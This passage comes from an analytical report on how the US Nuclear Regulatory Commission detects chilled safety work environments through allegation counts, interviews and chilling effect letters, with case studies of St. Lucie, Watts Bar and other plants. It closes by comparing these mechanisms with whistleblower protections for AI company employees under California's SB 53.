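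The 2024 thresholds were therefore 6.75, 9 and 13.5 allegations. Two sites, St. Lucie and Quad Cities, exceeded them. Sequoyah in Tennessee and Harris came close.

The median is three only if sites with no allegations are left out. The NRC listed 47 sites with at least one onsite allegation in 2024 and nine with none. Including all 56 sites lowers the median to two, which also lowers the thresholds.

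| Site | Reactors | Onsite allegations in 2024 | Threshold the NRC used | Threshold if sites with none counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie | 2 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Quad Cities | 2 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Sequoyah | 2 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Harris | 1 | 6 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| Columbia | 1 | 5 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| Davis-Besse | 1 | 5 | 6.75 | 4.5 |

With the lower thresholds, the NRC would have reviewed six sites instead of two. It may have good reasons to keep the list short, since reviews take time and most of these counts are small. But leaving out the quiet plants makes the rule less likely to detect a problem at the others.

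Small counts also vary by chance. If allegations arrived independently at an average of three a year, a one-reactor site would pass its threshold by chance about once in 30 years, and a two-reactor site about once in 900. With around 20 one-reactor sites, an occasional false alarm is likely, but chance does not explain St. Lucie's 20 allegations. Real allegations are less independent, because one dispute or one person can produce several. In 1996, allegations about Shieldalloy, a company that handled nuclear materials, rose from two to eight, and all eight came from the same private citizen (Baker, 1996, *Annual Report of the Allegation Advisor*).

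The rule has worked reasonably well for choosing which sites to examine. The NRC selected six sites for 2023 and 2024 and found a chilled department at three of them, Columbia, River Bend in Louisiana, and St. Lucie. But this result only measures how often the rule selects a site where the NRC then finds no chilled department. To learn how many chilled departments the rule misses, the NRC would have to examine plants with ordinary allegation counts just as thoroughly.

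The thresholds also rise and fall with the industry median. In 2025 the median was two, whether or not sites with no allegations are counted. If staff used the same rule, Hatch would qualify for review with seven allegations, although Sequoyah, which also has two reactors, did not qualify with eight the year before. Columbia, Palisades, River Bend and Wolf Creek would qualify too, though staff might make an allowance for Palisades, which was preparing to restart after a long shutdown. A relative rule is useful for finding plants that stand out, but if workers everywhere became half as willing to contact the NRC, the thresholds would also halve and much the same plants would qualify.

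### Why a plant that goes quiet attracts no attention

The rule flags only sites with high allegation counts. It would have flagged Millstone, which averaged 42 a year, several times any of today's thresholds. But Millstone's workers were still willing to go to the NRC. If they had distrusted it as much as they distrusted the company, the count might have been close to zero and the rule would not have flagged the site.

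A minimum count would not fix this, because most plants have so few allegations that a count of zero is not unusual. Davis-Besse in Ohio and Braidwood in Illinois each had five onsite allegations in 2024 and then none from January 2025 to May 2026. Five was high for both plants, which had each averaged 2.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, a 17-month gap would happen by chance about one time in 30, so one or two such gaps are to be expected among the country's more than 50 sites. The gaps therefore give no particular reason to worry about these plants, but the counts would look the same if workers had become afraid to call.

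Even a steep fall in allegations can be hard to explain. NRC staff also counted allegations about suppliers, including Burns International Security, which provided guards. The count for Burns rose from 2 in fiscal 1992 to 22 in fiscal 1995, then dropped to zero in the first eight months of fiscal 1996. Most of the allegations concerned plants owned by Commonwealth Edison, which had been cutting its armed guards, and Baker thought the cuts might have affected the number. The remaining guards may have had nothing to complain about once the cuts were over, or the people most willing to complain may have been among those who left.

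Managers can also lower a count. In 2023, workers who reported a chilling effect most often blamed their managers' actions. Some managers asked employees why they had written a condition report, and others told them to discuss concerns with management before writing one or talking to the NRC. If workers comply, both the plant and the NRC will receive fewer reports, and the plant will look better in the monthly tables.

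Allegations at St. Lucie fell from 20 to 2, more likely because the work environment had recovered than because workers had again become afraid to raise concerns. The company had taken corrective action, and NRC inspectors who returned in March 2025 found no new problems. This judgement depends on the inspection, since the count alone is consistent with either explanation.

### What NRC staff concluded in 1997

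The NRC recognized most of these difficulties long ago. In January 1997 its acting top staff official sent the commissioners *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations* (Thompson, 1997), a paper on the plants with the most allegations the previous year. The paper covered St. Lucie, Salem in New Jersey, San Onofre in California and Watts Bar in Tennessee. It left out Millstone because the NRC was already giving that plant so much attention.

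Staff sorted five years of allegations from each plant by source and by outcome, and picked out those that involved harassment. They then discussed the results with the NRC officials who knew the plants. They found it difficult to draw conclusions about any plant, or to compare one with another, from the raw numbers. A count depends on how free workers feel to speak, but also on:

- how many safety problems they know about
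- how familiar they are with the NRC's process
- how worried they are about their jobs
- how well they get on with management
- how many people work at the site

In 1996, worry about losing jobs was an obvious possible explanation for the rise in allegations at three plants that had been cutting staff. Allegations rose from 3 in fiscal 1993 to 44 in fiscal 1996 at St. Lucie, from 4 in 1992 to 37 at Salem, and from 4 to 27 at San Onofre. St. Lucie's owner had cut its workforce by about 13 percent in a year, and San Onofre had dismissed 190 people.

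Layoffs could raise the allegation count because having fewer workers might create real safety problems. Workers who have lost their jobs also have less reason to fear their employer, and some may use a safety complaint to pursue a grievance. But layoffs could lower the count if the remaining workers keep quiet to protect their jobs. All of this might happen at the same plant in the same year, and the total would show only the net effect.

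Publicity probably raised the counts too. Baker projected about 200 more reactor allegations in fiscal 1996 than in the year before. Callers to the NRC mentioned layoffs, cost cutting and *Time*'s cover story about Millstone. Someone at another plant who read about George Galatis could have decided to call the NRC even though nothing at their own plant had changed. The call might reveal an old problem, but the higher count would not show that conditions had recently worsened.

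Allegations sometimes rise after a real fault frightens workers. In mid-2021, several workers at Columbia took in radioactive material after an airborne release. Onsite allegations there rose from 3 that year to 11 in 2022, and the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report, Calendar Year 2022* notes that most of the radiation-protection concerns in the agency's western region came from Columbia. The NRC wants workers to raise concerns after an accident like that. It concluded that most of Columbia's workers were not hesitant to do so, but a year later it found a chilled work environment in the operations department.

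The Millstone review group advised staff not to discount evidence of discrimination because many other employees had experienced no problem. It considered even one punished employee a problem that needed fixing. A rule based on allegation counts can also obscure such a case, because it gives a single convincing complaint about retaliation the same weight as a mistaken one about a pump.

### Comparing complaints inside and outside the plant

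Thompson thought the NRC needed to compare the number of allegations it received with the number of concerns workers took to the plant's own programs, such as the ECP, but it had only the first number. He explained what two of the four combinations of high and low numbers might mean. The other two are harder to interpret.

| Concerns raised inside the plant | Allegations to the NRC | Possible meaning |
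|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Thompson's reading: workers think the plant's programs are ineffective, or the environment discourages them from speaking |
| Many | Few | Thompson's reading: workers think the programs are effective, and the environment encourages them to speak |
| Many | Many | No reading from Thompson. The plant may have many faults, or workers may be trying every channel because the first one failed |
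| Few | Few | No reading from Thompson. There may be little to report, supervisors may be fixing problems before anyone uses a formal program, or workers may be afraid of both channels |

The first combination fits Millstone before 1996. The ratio also gives early warning of a change, because workers who stop trusting the company may start calling the NRC before the total looks unusual.

At Salem in 1996, both the company and the NRC were receiving many concerns. The plant's owner had set up a formal ECP in early 1995, and by November 1996 the program had received 223 concerns and substantiated about half of them. The NRC received 37 allegations in fiscal 1996, almost three times as many as the year before. The company's survey found that more than 80 percent of employees had confidence in its processes. Employees could have been learning that they were allowed to complain, or they could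 have had a great deal to complain about. Both were probably true to some extent, since new managers were raising standards while the company cut staff. When counts are high, at least people are reporting concerns, and someone can check them.

When both numbers are low, there is much less to check. A plant might have very few formal complaints because it is well run and has good supervisors, or because workers fear retaliation after seeing what happened to the last person who complained. A better comparison would include the corrective action program. If workers write plenty of condition reports, including some about awkward or expensive problems, then few concerns reported to the employee concerns program (ECP) are not much of a worry. If condition reports have also fallen sharply, workers' reluctance to speak up is a likelier explanation, although a plant with fewer faults would also produce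 fewer reports.

Thompson's two readings are also less certain than they look. Many internal concerns and few allegations could mean that workers trust the company, or that they do not trust the NRC to protect their names. Many of the internal concerns may also have little to do with safety. Thompson claimed only that each pattern "may be an indication" of the environment. Elsewhere in the paper, the staff said they could track changes in how much workers used each channel but did not think it possible to measure trust itself with numbers.

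The two plants that NRC staff reviewed in 2024 offer a small test of the idea. At both, NRC staff asked the people who ran the ECP what they had seen. At St. Lucie, ECP staff had noticed more concerns from the operations department, as the NRC had, but they had seen no discrimination concerns, while the NRC had received six. So on the most sensitive subject, workers were going to the regulator and avoiding the company. At Quad Cities, workers were using both channels. The ECP had received more nuclear safety concerns than the year before, and both ECP staff and the NRC had noticed a trend in the radiation-protection department.

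NRC inspections in 2024 found a chilled work environment in one department at St. Lucie and an adequate environment at Quad Cities. These findings fit the comparison, whereas the NRC's allegation counts alone would not have distinguished the two plants, since both were far above normal. But these are only two plants, and the difference at St. Lucie was clearest in a single category with six concerns. The result is encouraging for the method but is weak evidence that the method would work across the industry.

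### Vogtle and Watts Bar

The two new reactors at Vogtle show how much a construction project can affect a site's allegation count. They had 24 onsite allegations in 2020, 38 in 2021 and 28 in 2022, then 5 in 2023 and 4 in 2024. The first new reactor began commercial operation in July 2023 and the second in April 2024, so the count fell as construction was ending.

The pandemic probably did not cause the fall, since allegations were rising again nationally by then. A general change at Southern Nuclear is also an unlikely cause, because the older reactors next door had only one onsite allegation in 2021, when the new ones had 38. The cause of the high count was specific to the project and largely disappeared when the project ended.

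This still does not show whether builders at Vogtle felt free to raise concerns. The NRC thought most of them did, but the project also had more discrimination concerns than any other site in 2022, and several complaints of a chilled environment from different departments. If some of those complaints were justified, the problem went away when construction ended, without anyone having to fix it.

A fair comparison between sites requires dividing each count by the number of workers, but the NRC's tables give no workforce figures. St. Lucie had 20 allegations in 2024, and the NRC assumes in its rule that roughly 800 to 1,000 people work at the site, which gives about one allegation for every 45 workers. Vogtle's 38 allegations in 2021 would match that rate if about 1,700 people worked there, but building two large reactors takes several thousand. St. Lucie was therefore probably more worrying,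 even though it had about half as many allegations.

Watts Bar looked like a similar case in the 1990s. TVA, the federal utility, was finishing its first reactor there, which began commercial operation in May 1996. Allegations peaked at 68 in fiscal 1994 and dropped to 32 in fiscal 1996. As at Vogtle, the workforce was shrinking.

But a smaller workforce does not explain the details very well. If it were the main cause, allegations from departing contractors should have fallen too, but they rose. The biggest drop was in allegations from TVA's own employees, from 43 in fiscal 1992 to 11 in fiscal 1996. Allegations of harassment and intimidation fell from 27 to 7. Something besides headcount had probably changed for TVA's staff.

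The fall in allegations had some hopeful explanations. TVA had corrected many faults to get its licence and had built up a large ECP, the NRC had fined it heavily for discrimination, and NRC staff had seen morale improve as the plant started up. But concerns raised inside the plant also fell, to half the previous year's number in fiscal 1996. Watts Bar was moving towards low counts of both, which is the hardest combination to interpret. The NRC had inspected the ECP in 1993 and 1995, but its staff thought those inspections had focused on construction and did not represent conditions at the operating plant. They still recommended only that the NRC keep watching the trend. They may well have been right about the plant, but they were relying on a falling count to show that it was improving when nobody had tested the new environment.

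Years later, Watts Bar's count fell again, when both of its reactors were already running. An older edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* shows 29 allegations in 2018, 21 in 2019 and 6 in 2020. The pandemic could explain the low count in 2020, but the plant received only 7 in 2021 and 6 in 2022, while the national total recovered. Watts Bar's count then rose to 11 in 2023, enough for the NRC to select the plant for review, and the agency concluded that most workers were not hesitant to raise concerns. This makes it more plausible that the earlier fall reflected a better work environment, but the evidence came three years later, and only because the count had risen again.

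### Whether the NRC ever collected the missing numbers

Thompson wanted staff to start with the NRC's own allegation counts, identify the plants that exceeded some multiple of the average, and then look at internal concerns only at those plants. The average was 10 allegations per site in fiscal 1996, and six sites had more than twice as many.

The 2024 annual report describes much the same practice. Staff asked the concerns programs at St. Lucie and Quad Cities about trends, and the report describes the answers in general terms but gives no internal totals. Neither document describes routine collection of internal counts across the industry. The NRC has obtained numbers in particular cases, including Salem's 223 concerns and the figures Millstone supplied while under the NRC's order, but those plants already had a problem or a very high count.

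The NRC compares a plant's internal concerns with the allegations it receives only after those allegations have gone up, so it never makes the comparison at a plant where both numbers are low. Without figures from ordinary plants, NRC staff also cannot tell whether five internal concerns for every allegation is a healthy ratio or a poor one.

Collecting the numbers would take little extra work, since plants with an ECP already track its cases. The NRC would need a common definition of a concern, workforce figures for each site, and separate totals for employees and contractors. The harder problem is that managers would know what the NRC was looking for, and could improve their plant's ratio by recording trivial questions as concerns or by discouraging calls to the NRC. The figures would therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, and least reliable if the NRC used them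 to reward or punish plants.

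## How inspectors find a chilled department and what follows

NRC staff can use allegation counts to decide where to send inspectors. The inspectors then try to find out, mostly through interviews, whether people at the plant are afraid to raise safety concerns. The findings depend heavily on whom they interview. At St. Lucie in 2024, interviews with a dozen people from four departments pointed to a healthy work environment, while interviews with about 75 people in operations revealed a chilled one.

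### The inspection every plant gets

Every two years, a team of inspectors examines how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. The NRC's procedure, *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2024), allows about 250 hours for the inspection. The team reviews condition reports, audits and repairs. It must also confirm that the plant has a safety conscious work environment (SCWE) by interviewing employees and contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months.

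Most interviewees should be non-supervisors, from a cross-section of departments. The procedure sets no minimum number of interviews. Inspectors decide how many to hold after looking at the plant's surveys, its ECP records, allegations to the NRC and anything the resident inspectors have noticed, so a plant with few visible complaints will probably get few interviews. But if a department reports hardly any problems of its own, inspectors should consider whether people there are failing to report them.

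Some of the suggested questions are about the interviewee, such as whether it is worth the time to enter a problem into the plant's system, whether the ECP would keep their name confidential, and how managers react when a safety concern threatens the schedule. Others are about colleagues, such as whether the interviewee knows of anyone who hesitated to raise a concern or got a bad reaction after raising one. The questions about colleagues are probably more revealing, because it is easier to admit that a colleague is afraid than to admit your own fear. Few people will tell a federal inspector that they would keep quiet about a safety problem, and at Millstone everyone Little Harbor interviewed said they would report one.

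The NRC's standard for passing is fairly low. Employees need only seem willing to report nuclear safety concerns through at least one channel. Under a literal reading, a department could pass even if its workers distrusted every manager, as long as they would still call the NRC. However, inspectors should record a weakness if several people in a group hesitate to go to certain managers.

### The closer look

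If inspectors learn that people are reluctant to raise concerns, or that someone is discouraging them from doing so, they consult their regional managers about using Inspection Procedure 93100. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2011) sets out the steps and estimates that they take 60 to 80 hours.

Inspectors first review the past 18 months of allegations, ECP cases and corrective action records for chilling effects and for conditions that could cause them, such as heavy overtime, large backlogs and schedule pressure. Then they interview the people involved in the original concern, a few randomly chosen colleagues, a few people from other groups, the managers above them and the head of the ECP. If the fear seems to extend beyond one or two people, inspectors can hold focus groups of 8 to 12 people from the same work group, with supervisors in separate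 sessions. Under the procedure, 10 to 20 percent of each work group is a sufficient sample.

The questions are more specific than those in the routine inspection. Inspectors ask whether anyone got a negative response after writing a condition report, and whether anything in the past 18 months could have discouraged people from identifying a safety concern. They try to find out which concerns people hold back, which channels they avoid and whose behaviour caused the problem.

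Random selection partly protects people who have complained, because being called to an interview does not mark anyone as a complainer. Inspectors also report the answers in aggregate. Anyone who wants the NRC to deal with a particular concern has to contact the inspectors separately, and the NRC then handles it as an allegation.

The 2011 procedure does not specify who randomly selects the interviewees. The NRC's 2021 draft revision, *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup*, would have had inspectors choose names themselves from the plant's organization charts and focus on the department where the concern arose. Both changes make sense, the first because a manager who picks the interviewees can leave out the people most likely to complain, even without meaning to.

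Inspectors cannot use either inspection to force a plant to improve its work environment. They can describe a chilled department in a public report, but no regulation requires a SCWE, so they can cite a violation only if the plant has broken some other rule.

### What a chilling effect letter can compel

When the NRC concludes that a work environment is chilled and needs correcting, it typically sends the company a chilling effect letter to explain its findings and ask what the company will do about them.

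The NRC required the University of Missouri to respond to a chilling effect at its research reactor even though an investigation had identified no violation. The investigation, in 2000, substantiated an anonymous allegation that managers had created the chilling effect, but not a senior scientist's claim of discrimination. The NRC's letter (2001) gave the university 60 days to reply in writing and under oath. The university had to assess whether staff could report problems without fear, and whether the steps it had taken after two discrimination violations in 1994 were still working. The letter cited the NRC's powers under the Atomic Energy Act, including the section on revoking licences.

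The NRC can compel a sworn answer without proving that anyone broke a rule. In its letter, the NRC did not tell the university how to repair its work environment, and it requested but did not require a public meeting about the results. A company that gives a poor answer risks more inspections or an order like the one at Millstone.

### St. Lucie in 2024

The NRC told Florida Power & Light (FPL), the owner of the St. Lucie plant, that a spike in allegations had prompted an inspection of the plant's work environment, according to The Tributary, a Florida news outlet that investigated St. Lucie with the Tampa Bay Times in 2025. Most of the allegations came from FPL employees. The NRC counted only 4 percent as anonymous, although The Tributary called them anonymous.

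On 28 June the NRC completed its routine inspection. The team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the ECP. They may have preferred to go to their supervisors, but if they stop trusting their supervisors, a program they are hesitant to use will not help them much.

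A specially qualified safety culture assessor led a separate evaluation of the operations department. After about 75 interviews, the team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment and that most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

The Tributary reported from the inspection records that operators had described several incidents, widely known at the plant, in which senior managers reacted to people who raised safety concerns in ways that could look like retaliation. Most operations staff were reluctant to raise concerns with anyone above their direct supervisor, and they believed top managers cared only about production. Some feared the company might record their IP addresses if they filed anonymous complaints online, so they passed concerns through a union representative instead.

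A company can offer an anonymous channel and still fail to get reports through it. Operators' suspicion that FPL might log their addresses mattered more than whether it did. The union representative was a sensible substitute for the online system, but managers who looked only at that system would have seen fewer concerns and might have thought there was less to worry about.

### Why the department matters

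The 12 interviews indicated a healthy work environment, but that finding applied only to the interviewees' departments. If the NRC had not examined operations separately, it could have reported a good work environment at a plant where most operators did not trust senior management.

The evidence was limited even for those four departments, because twelve interviews average only three per department. Suppose a department has 50 people and ten of them are afraid to speak but would admit it to an inspector. If inspectors pick three people at random, they have about an even chance of missing all ten. With five interviews, the low end of the range in the closer inspection, the chance is still about 31 percent, and with ten it is about 8 percent. The real chances are higher, because some frightened people won't admit it.

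Of the four departments that appeared healthy, chemistry is the obvious one to doubt. About a fifth of the concerns in the NRC's account of St. Lucie's allegations that year related to it. The NRC identified no wider trend there, and a few unhappy employees could account for the complaints, but about three interviews are too few to tell.

Plant-wide surveys can hide the same problem. If 45 of the 75 operators at a plant with 600 workers would not raise concerns through their chain of command, but everyone else would, a survey would show more than 92 percent of workers willing. Managers would probably be pleased with that figure, although most of the people who run the reactors would be keeping concerns from them.

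A state audit was also more reassuring. The Florida Public Service Commission's *FPL Nuclear Operations Audit* covered St. Lucie and FPL's other nuclear plant, Turkey Point, from 2017 to 2023. According to The Tributary, the audit staff concluded that no similar safety culture issues seemed to have arisen since 2019. They had read minutes of management meetings, which recorded senior managers' harsh opinions of the plants' performance. But those minutes are unlikely to include concerns that operators were afraid to raise with senior managers.

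### No violation and no letter

The NRC cited no violation over the chilled department, and it issued no chilling effect letters to anyone in 2024. FPL spokesperson Ellen Meyers told The Tributary that the NRC had not cited FPL because the company was already working to correct the problems. Meyers also pointed out that both of FPL's nuclear plants had green ratings, the NRC's best grade for safety performance. The NRC (2025) concluded that St. Lucie had "operated safely throughout 2024".

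The NRC's conclusion is compatible with a chilled department, because a reactor can run safely for a year while its operators keep quiet about their concerns. It also shows that a finding about the work environment has little effect on a plant's official rating. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told The Tributary that inspectors are discouraged from escalating their findings, and that green ratings mean less as a result.

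In an earlier case at St. Lucie, in 2017, an FPL vice president cancelled a contract worker's assignment after the worker raised a safety concern. FPL and the contractor, Framatome, argued that the worker had lost no working time, but the NRC cited FPL and proposed a $232,000 fine, according to *Nuclear Employer Alert*. The cancelled assignment cost FPL more in penalties than a finding that most operators would not use their chain of command. This difference follows from the law, which protects individuals from specific acts of retaliation, but it gives a company more reason to avoid a provable act against one person than to avoid frightening a whole department.

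The NRC had reasonable grounds for not sending a letter. If FPL had already accepted the finding and begun corrective action, the NRC could check the results by inspecting again. But the same reasoning could have applied at Watts Bar in 2016, where the NRC sent a letter even though it thought managers understood the problem. A letter would also have reached the workforce more effectively than a technical inspection report. Workers who have watched managers punish people for speaking up may need to see the regulator respond publicly before they raise concerns again.

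### What the return visits found

Inspectors reviewed FPL's corrective actions in December 2024. In March 2025 they came back, looked at independent safety culture assessments from November and February, and interviewed 29 people, most of them from operations. They identified no new safety culture issues.

The inspectors' finding of no new issues is encouraging, especially since they returned to the department where they had found the problem. But it is a weaker result than finding that most operators would now use their chain of command, and the follow-up sample was less than half the size of the original. The NRC planned more inspections for the rest of 2025.

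The Tributary found no onsite allegations from St. Lucie in the first half of 2025, but this is weak evidence either way, since the work environment may have improved or workers may have been afraid to raise concerns.

The finding had no apparent effect on the plant's future. In April 2026 the NRC renewed the licences of St. Lucie's two reactors until 2056 and 2063, as FPL (2026) announced. People who start work there now could spend their whole careers at the plant, so it matters whether the improvements to the work environment last.

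### Quad Cities

Quad Cities, the other plant the NRC selected for closer review in 2024, got a much more thorough routine inspection. Late that year, inspectors held focus groups and interviews with 179 people from operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance and security, including first-line supervisors. They also interviewed department managers and the head of the ECP. They judged the work environment adequate and found that the plant had dealt with the problems identified in a closer inspection under Procedure 93100 in August 2023.

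The NRC had received only one allegation of a chilled environment at Quad Cities in 2024. It was anonymous and too vague to evaluate, so the NRC could have done little with it without interviews. More of the plant's allegations involved security than any other department, and the inspectors included security staff in their sample.

After routine inspections in the same year, the NRC described the work environments at two plants, each with two reactors, as satisfactory. One result came from 179 people in five departments and the other from 12 people in four. The first is much stronger evidence, but a reader who saw only the conclusions would not know that.

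### Watts Bar after the letter

The NRC began reviewing the work environment at Watts Bar, TVA's plant in Tennessee, in 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017). On 23 March 2016 it sent TVA a chilling effect letter about the operations department. Operators did not feel free to raise concerns through every available channel because they feared retaliation. The NRC (2016) was also concerned that people outside the control room might have improperly influenced and directed some licensed operators. The Chattanoogan's *NRC Schedules TVA Update Meeting* (2017) identified those people as TVA managers. This was serious because licensed operators must be able to put safety ahead of a manager's schedule.

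TVA had 30 days to respond with a plan. Its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) is dated 22 April, the thirtieth day. A public meeting was to follow.

In September, six inspectors, including a human factors specialist and two people from the NRC's allegation staff, spent four days at the plant. They randomly selected 10 to 20 percent of the employees in eight departments and spoke to 136 people, including managers, in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016) reports the results in unusual detail.

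Most licensed operators reported slight improvements and said they could do their jobs without undue outside pressure. But the inspectors found serious weaknesses across the plant that the NRC had not previously recognized. Nearly everyone said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought retaliation was possible. Most did not believe managers or the corrective action program would deal with concerns promptly or properly.

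Many workers also defined "nuclear safety" very narrowly. They said they would not raise other kinds of concern, such as faulty procedures, long-standing equipment problems and work orders closed before the work was finished, though all of these can affect nuclear safety. A worker could therefore truthfully tell an inspector that she would report any nuclear safety concern and still keep quiet about an equipment fault. Interviewers need to ask what people think the term covers.

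Employees gave several reasons for their distrust:

- Some departments had had between six and sixteen managers in six years, which encouraged short-term decisions.
- Managers sometimes passed work to employees or contractors who were less likely to raise issues.
- Some believed that supervisors who regularly took concerns to higher managers got ridicule and worse performance reviews.
- They confused the ECP's anonymous surveys with others that asked for their age range, gender and work unit, so they did not regard the ECP's surveys as anonymous.

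TVA's first response to the letter had also annoyed employees, because managers emphasized that the problem was one of "perception", which employees took as an attempt to play it down. The word came from the NRC's letter, and perception is central to the NRC's definition of a chilling effect. But a manager who says workers perceive retaliation can easily seem to be saying they imagined it. Employees noticed that TVA took more responsibility in later messages.

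The NRC told TVA that it was not meeting the agency's expectations for safety culture or a safety-conscious work environment. The inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance, although the NRC had already linked one violation that year to the work environment. The plant therefore received a critical report and more monitoring but no penalty from this inspection, even though fear of retaliation was widespread there.

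Many employees doubted that the improvements would last, and some thought the refuelling outage in spring 2017 would be the real test, because schedule pressure rises during outages. The NRC (2017) interviewed staff again in its next inspection, and that November, 19 months after the letter, it was still holding public meetings on TVA's progress. Gay Henson, a union official who dealt with a chilled environment at a TVA nuclear site, told The Tributary that undoing the damage there took years. Watts Bar's onsite allegations did not fall sharply until 2020.

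### Whether frightened people tell inspectors

St. Lucie and Watts Bar show that workers can reveal fear in on-site interviews instead of giving only polite answers. In both cases, workers told federal inspectors that they were afraid of managers who worked in the same plant. But the fear was widespread in both cases, so inspectors could find it even if some frightened workers were not candid.

They are less likely to detect fear that extends to the NRC itself. According to an NRC blog post that Kearney (2016) reproduced, some employees at Watts Bar and other plants said they might be reluctant to talk about safety even to the agency. Others who felt the same way may have said nothing to the NRC at all.

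Workers may reveal more fear in surveys than in interviews. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* cites surveys from 2016 in which only 36 percent of maintenance workers felt free to report problems and concerns. In the September interviews, nearly everyone across the plant said they were willing to raise nuclear safety concerns. The two results may be compatible, since workers can be willing to raise concerns without feeling free to, and the surveys asked about all kinds of problems, not just nuclear safety. Still, a manager who saw only the interview answer about willingness would have viewed the plant far too favourably.

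Branch and Olson (2011) give a more basic reason for caution in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the NRC. They concluded that some of the most powerful parts of an organization's culture are not "reliably described by individual reports", because they consist of assumptions people rarely examine. An operator who has never seen anyone challenge the schedule may not think fear is the reason. They also found that attempts to change a culture often fail, and recommended checking later that problems have not returned. The relapse at the Missouri reactor supports that advice.

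Inspectors can compare their interviews with the plant's own assessments, but those assessments may not be fully independent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, staff of Watts Bar's employee concerns program wrote the executive summary of a report by independent investigators. Inspectors could easily miss this kind of influence because the NRC's routine procedure directs them to concentrate on how a plant responds to an assessment rather than on the assessment's methods.

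Industry critics have worried more about false alarms, and the Nuclear Energy Institute included them in its objections to the rule the NRC considered in 1997. Interviews can produce false alarms when a few angry people dominate a focus group. Larger random samples are the best protection, and they also make inspectors less likely to overlook a frightened minority.

The inspectors' employer, the NRC, may also affect the results. Lochbaum (2017) reported that in a 2012 survey, 39 percent of NRC staff felt unable to raise a safety concern with their supervisors without fear of retaliation. That figure is old and may no longer hold. But if Lyman is right that inspectors are discouraged from escalating findings, an inspector could hear that workers at a plant fear retaliation and still write a mild report.

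### Fewer inspection hours

The NRC's plan to cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent makes the number of interviews more important. If the cut fell evenly, the routine two-year inspection would shrink from about 250 hours to 155. But it may not, and the NRC could preserve the interviews by spending less time on documents.

Interviews take fairly little inspector time. The 2021 draft procedure allots one inspector and half an hour to an interview, and two inspectors and an hour to a focus group. At those rates, the sessions at Watts Bar would have taken about 45 inspector-hours, and the 12 interviews at St. Lucie about six, not counting preparation and analysis.

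Inspectors would be tempted to save that difference of about 40 hours by shortening the inspection. The procedure sets no minimum number of interviews, so a team that speaks to 12 people can still report that a plant has a healthy work environment. A minimum sample for each department, published alongside the conclusion, would make it harder to rely on so few interviews without anyone noticing.

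## What channels AI company employees have now

Employees of AI companies in the United States have some legal protection if they report a serious danger, mainly under a 2025 California law, and some can use an anonymous reporting line at work. The companies have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors or its routine interviews with staff. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the legal protections and reporting lines work, because no US law requires the companies to publish how many concerns their staff raise or what happens to those concerns.

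In an invented example, an evaluator at a large AI company tests whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. She thinks the tests understate the model's abilities because the testers gave it too few attempts at each task. The company plans to release the model in a week. Like the engineer with the valve calculation, she has not seen anything go wrong, but she doubts a result that other people rely on.

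### What she can report under California law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies have probably crossed the thresholds since then.

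SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

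- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The evaluator is almost certainly covered, because her job is to measure one of these risks. Coverage is less certain for a security engineer or someone who prepares training data. The Institute thinks a court could read the definition to include either much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team.

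She may find it harder to say how dangerous the model is. She doesn't know that it could help kill more than 50 people, only that the tests were too weak to rule it out. The act requires her to have reasonable cause to believe in the danger, which is much less than proof, but she has to guess whether she meets that standard before she speaks. The Institute worries that this uncertainty will have a chilling effect. A nuclear worker can make an allegation to the NRC about a faulty valve without estimating how many people it might kill.

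Reporting a violation may be easier. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If the evaluator's company has promised to give each model enough attempts to show its full abilities, it may be breaking the law by running the weak tests. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation, whether or not SB 53 covers her.

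An AI company employee's protection depends partly on how precisely the company wrote its own rules, because vague promises give staff fewer violations to report.

As a contractor, she would probably have neither kind of protection. The Institute points out that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Some contractors who work full time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees. This is a serious gap if AI contractors are as exposed as the valve contractors were at Millstone.

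### Who receives the report

A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to tell her employer first. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute thinks the term may not include members of Congress. The act also doesn't explicitly protect her if she goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

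The Attorney General's office already ran a whistleblower hotline, but judging reports about AI models is new work for it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office announced it is hiring an AI expert. Assessing the evaluator's report would require working out whether more attempts would have changed the result, which probably means rerunning the tests on a model that only the company has.

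Even if the office concluded that she was right, it might not be able to do much. The Institute found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of critical incidents, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. The NRC, by contrast, can send inspectors to get and check the valve calculation, and can order a reactor to stay shut down.

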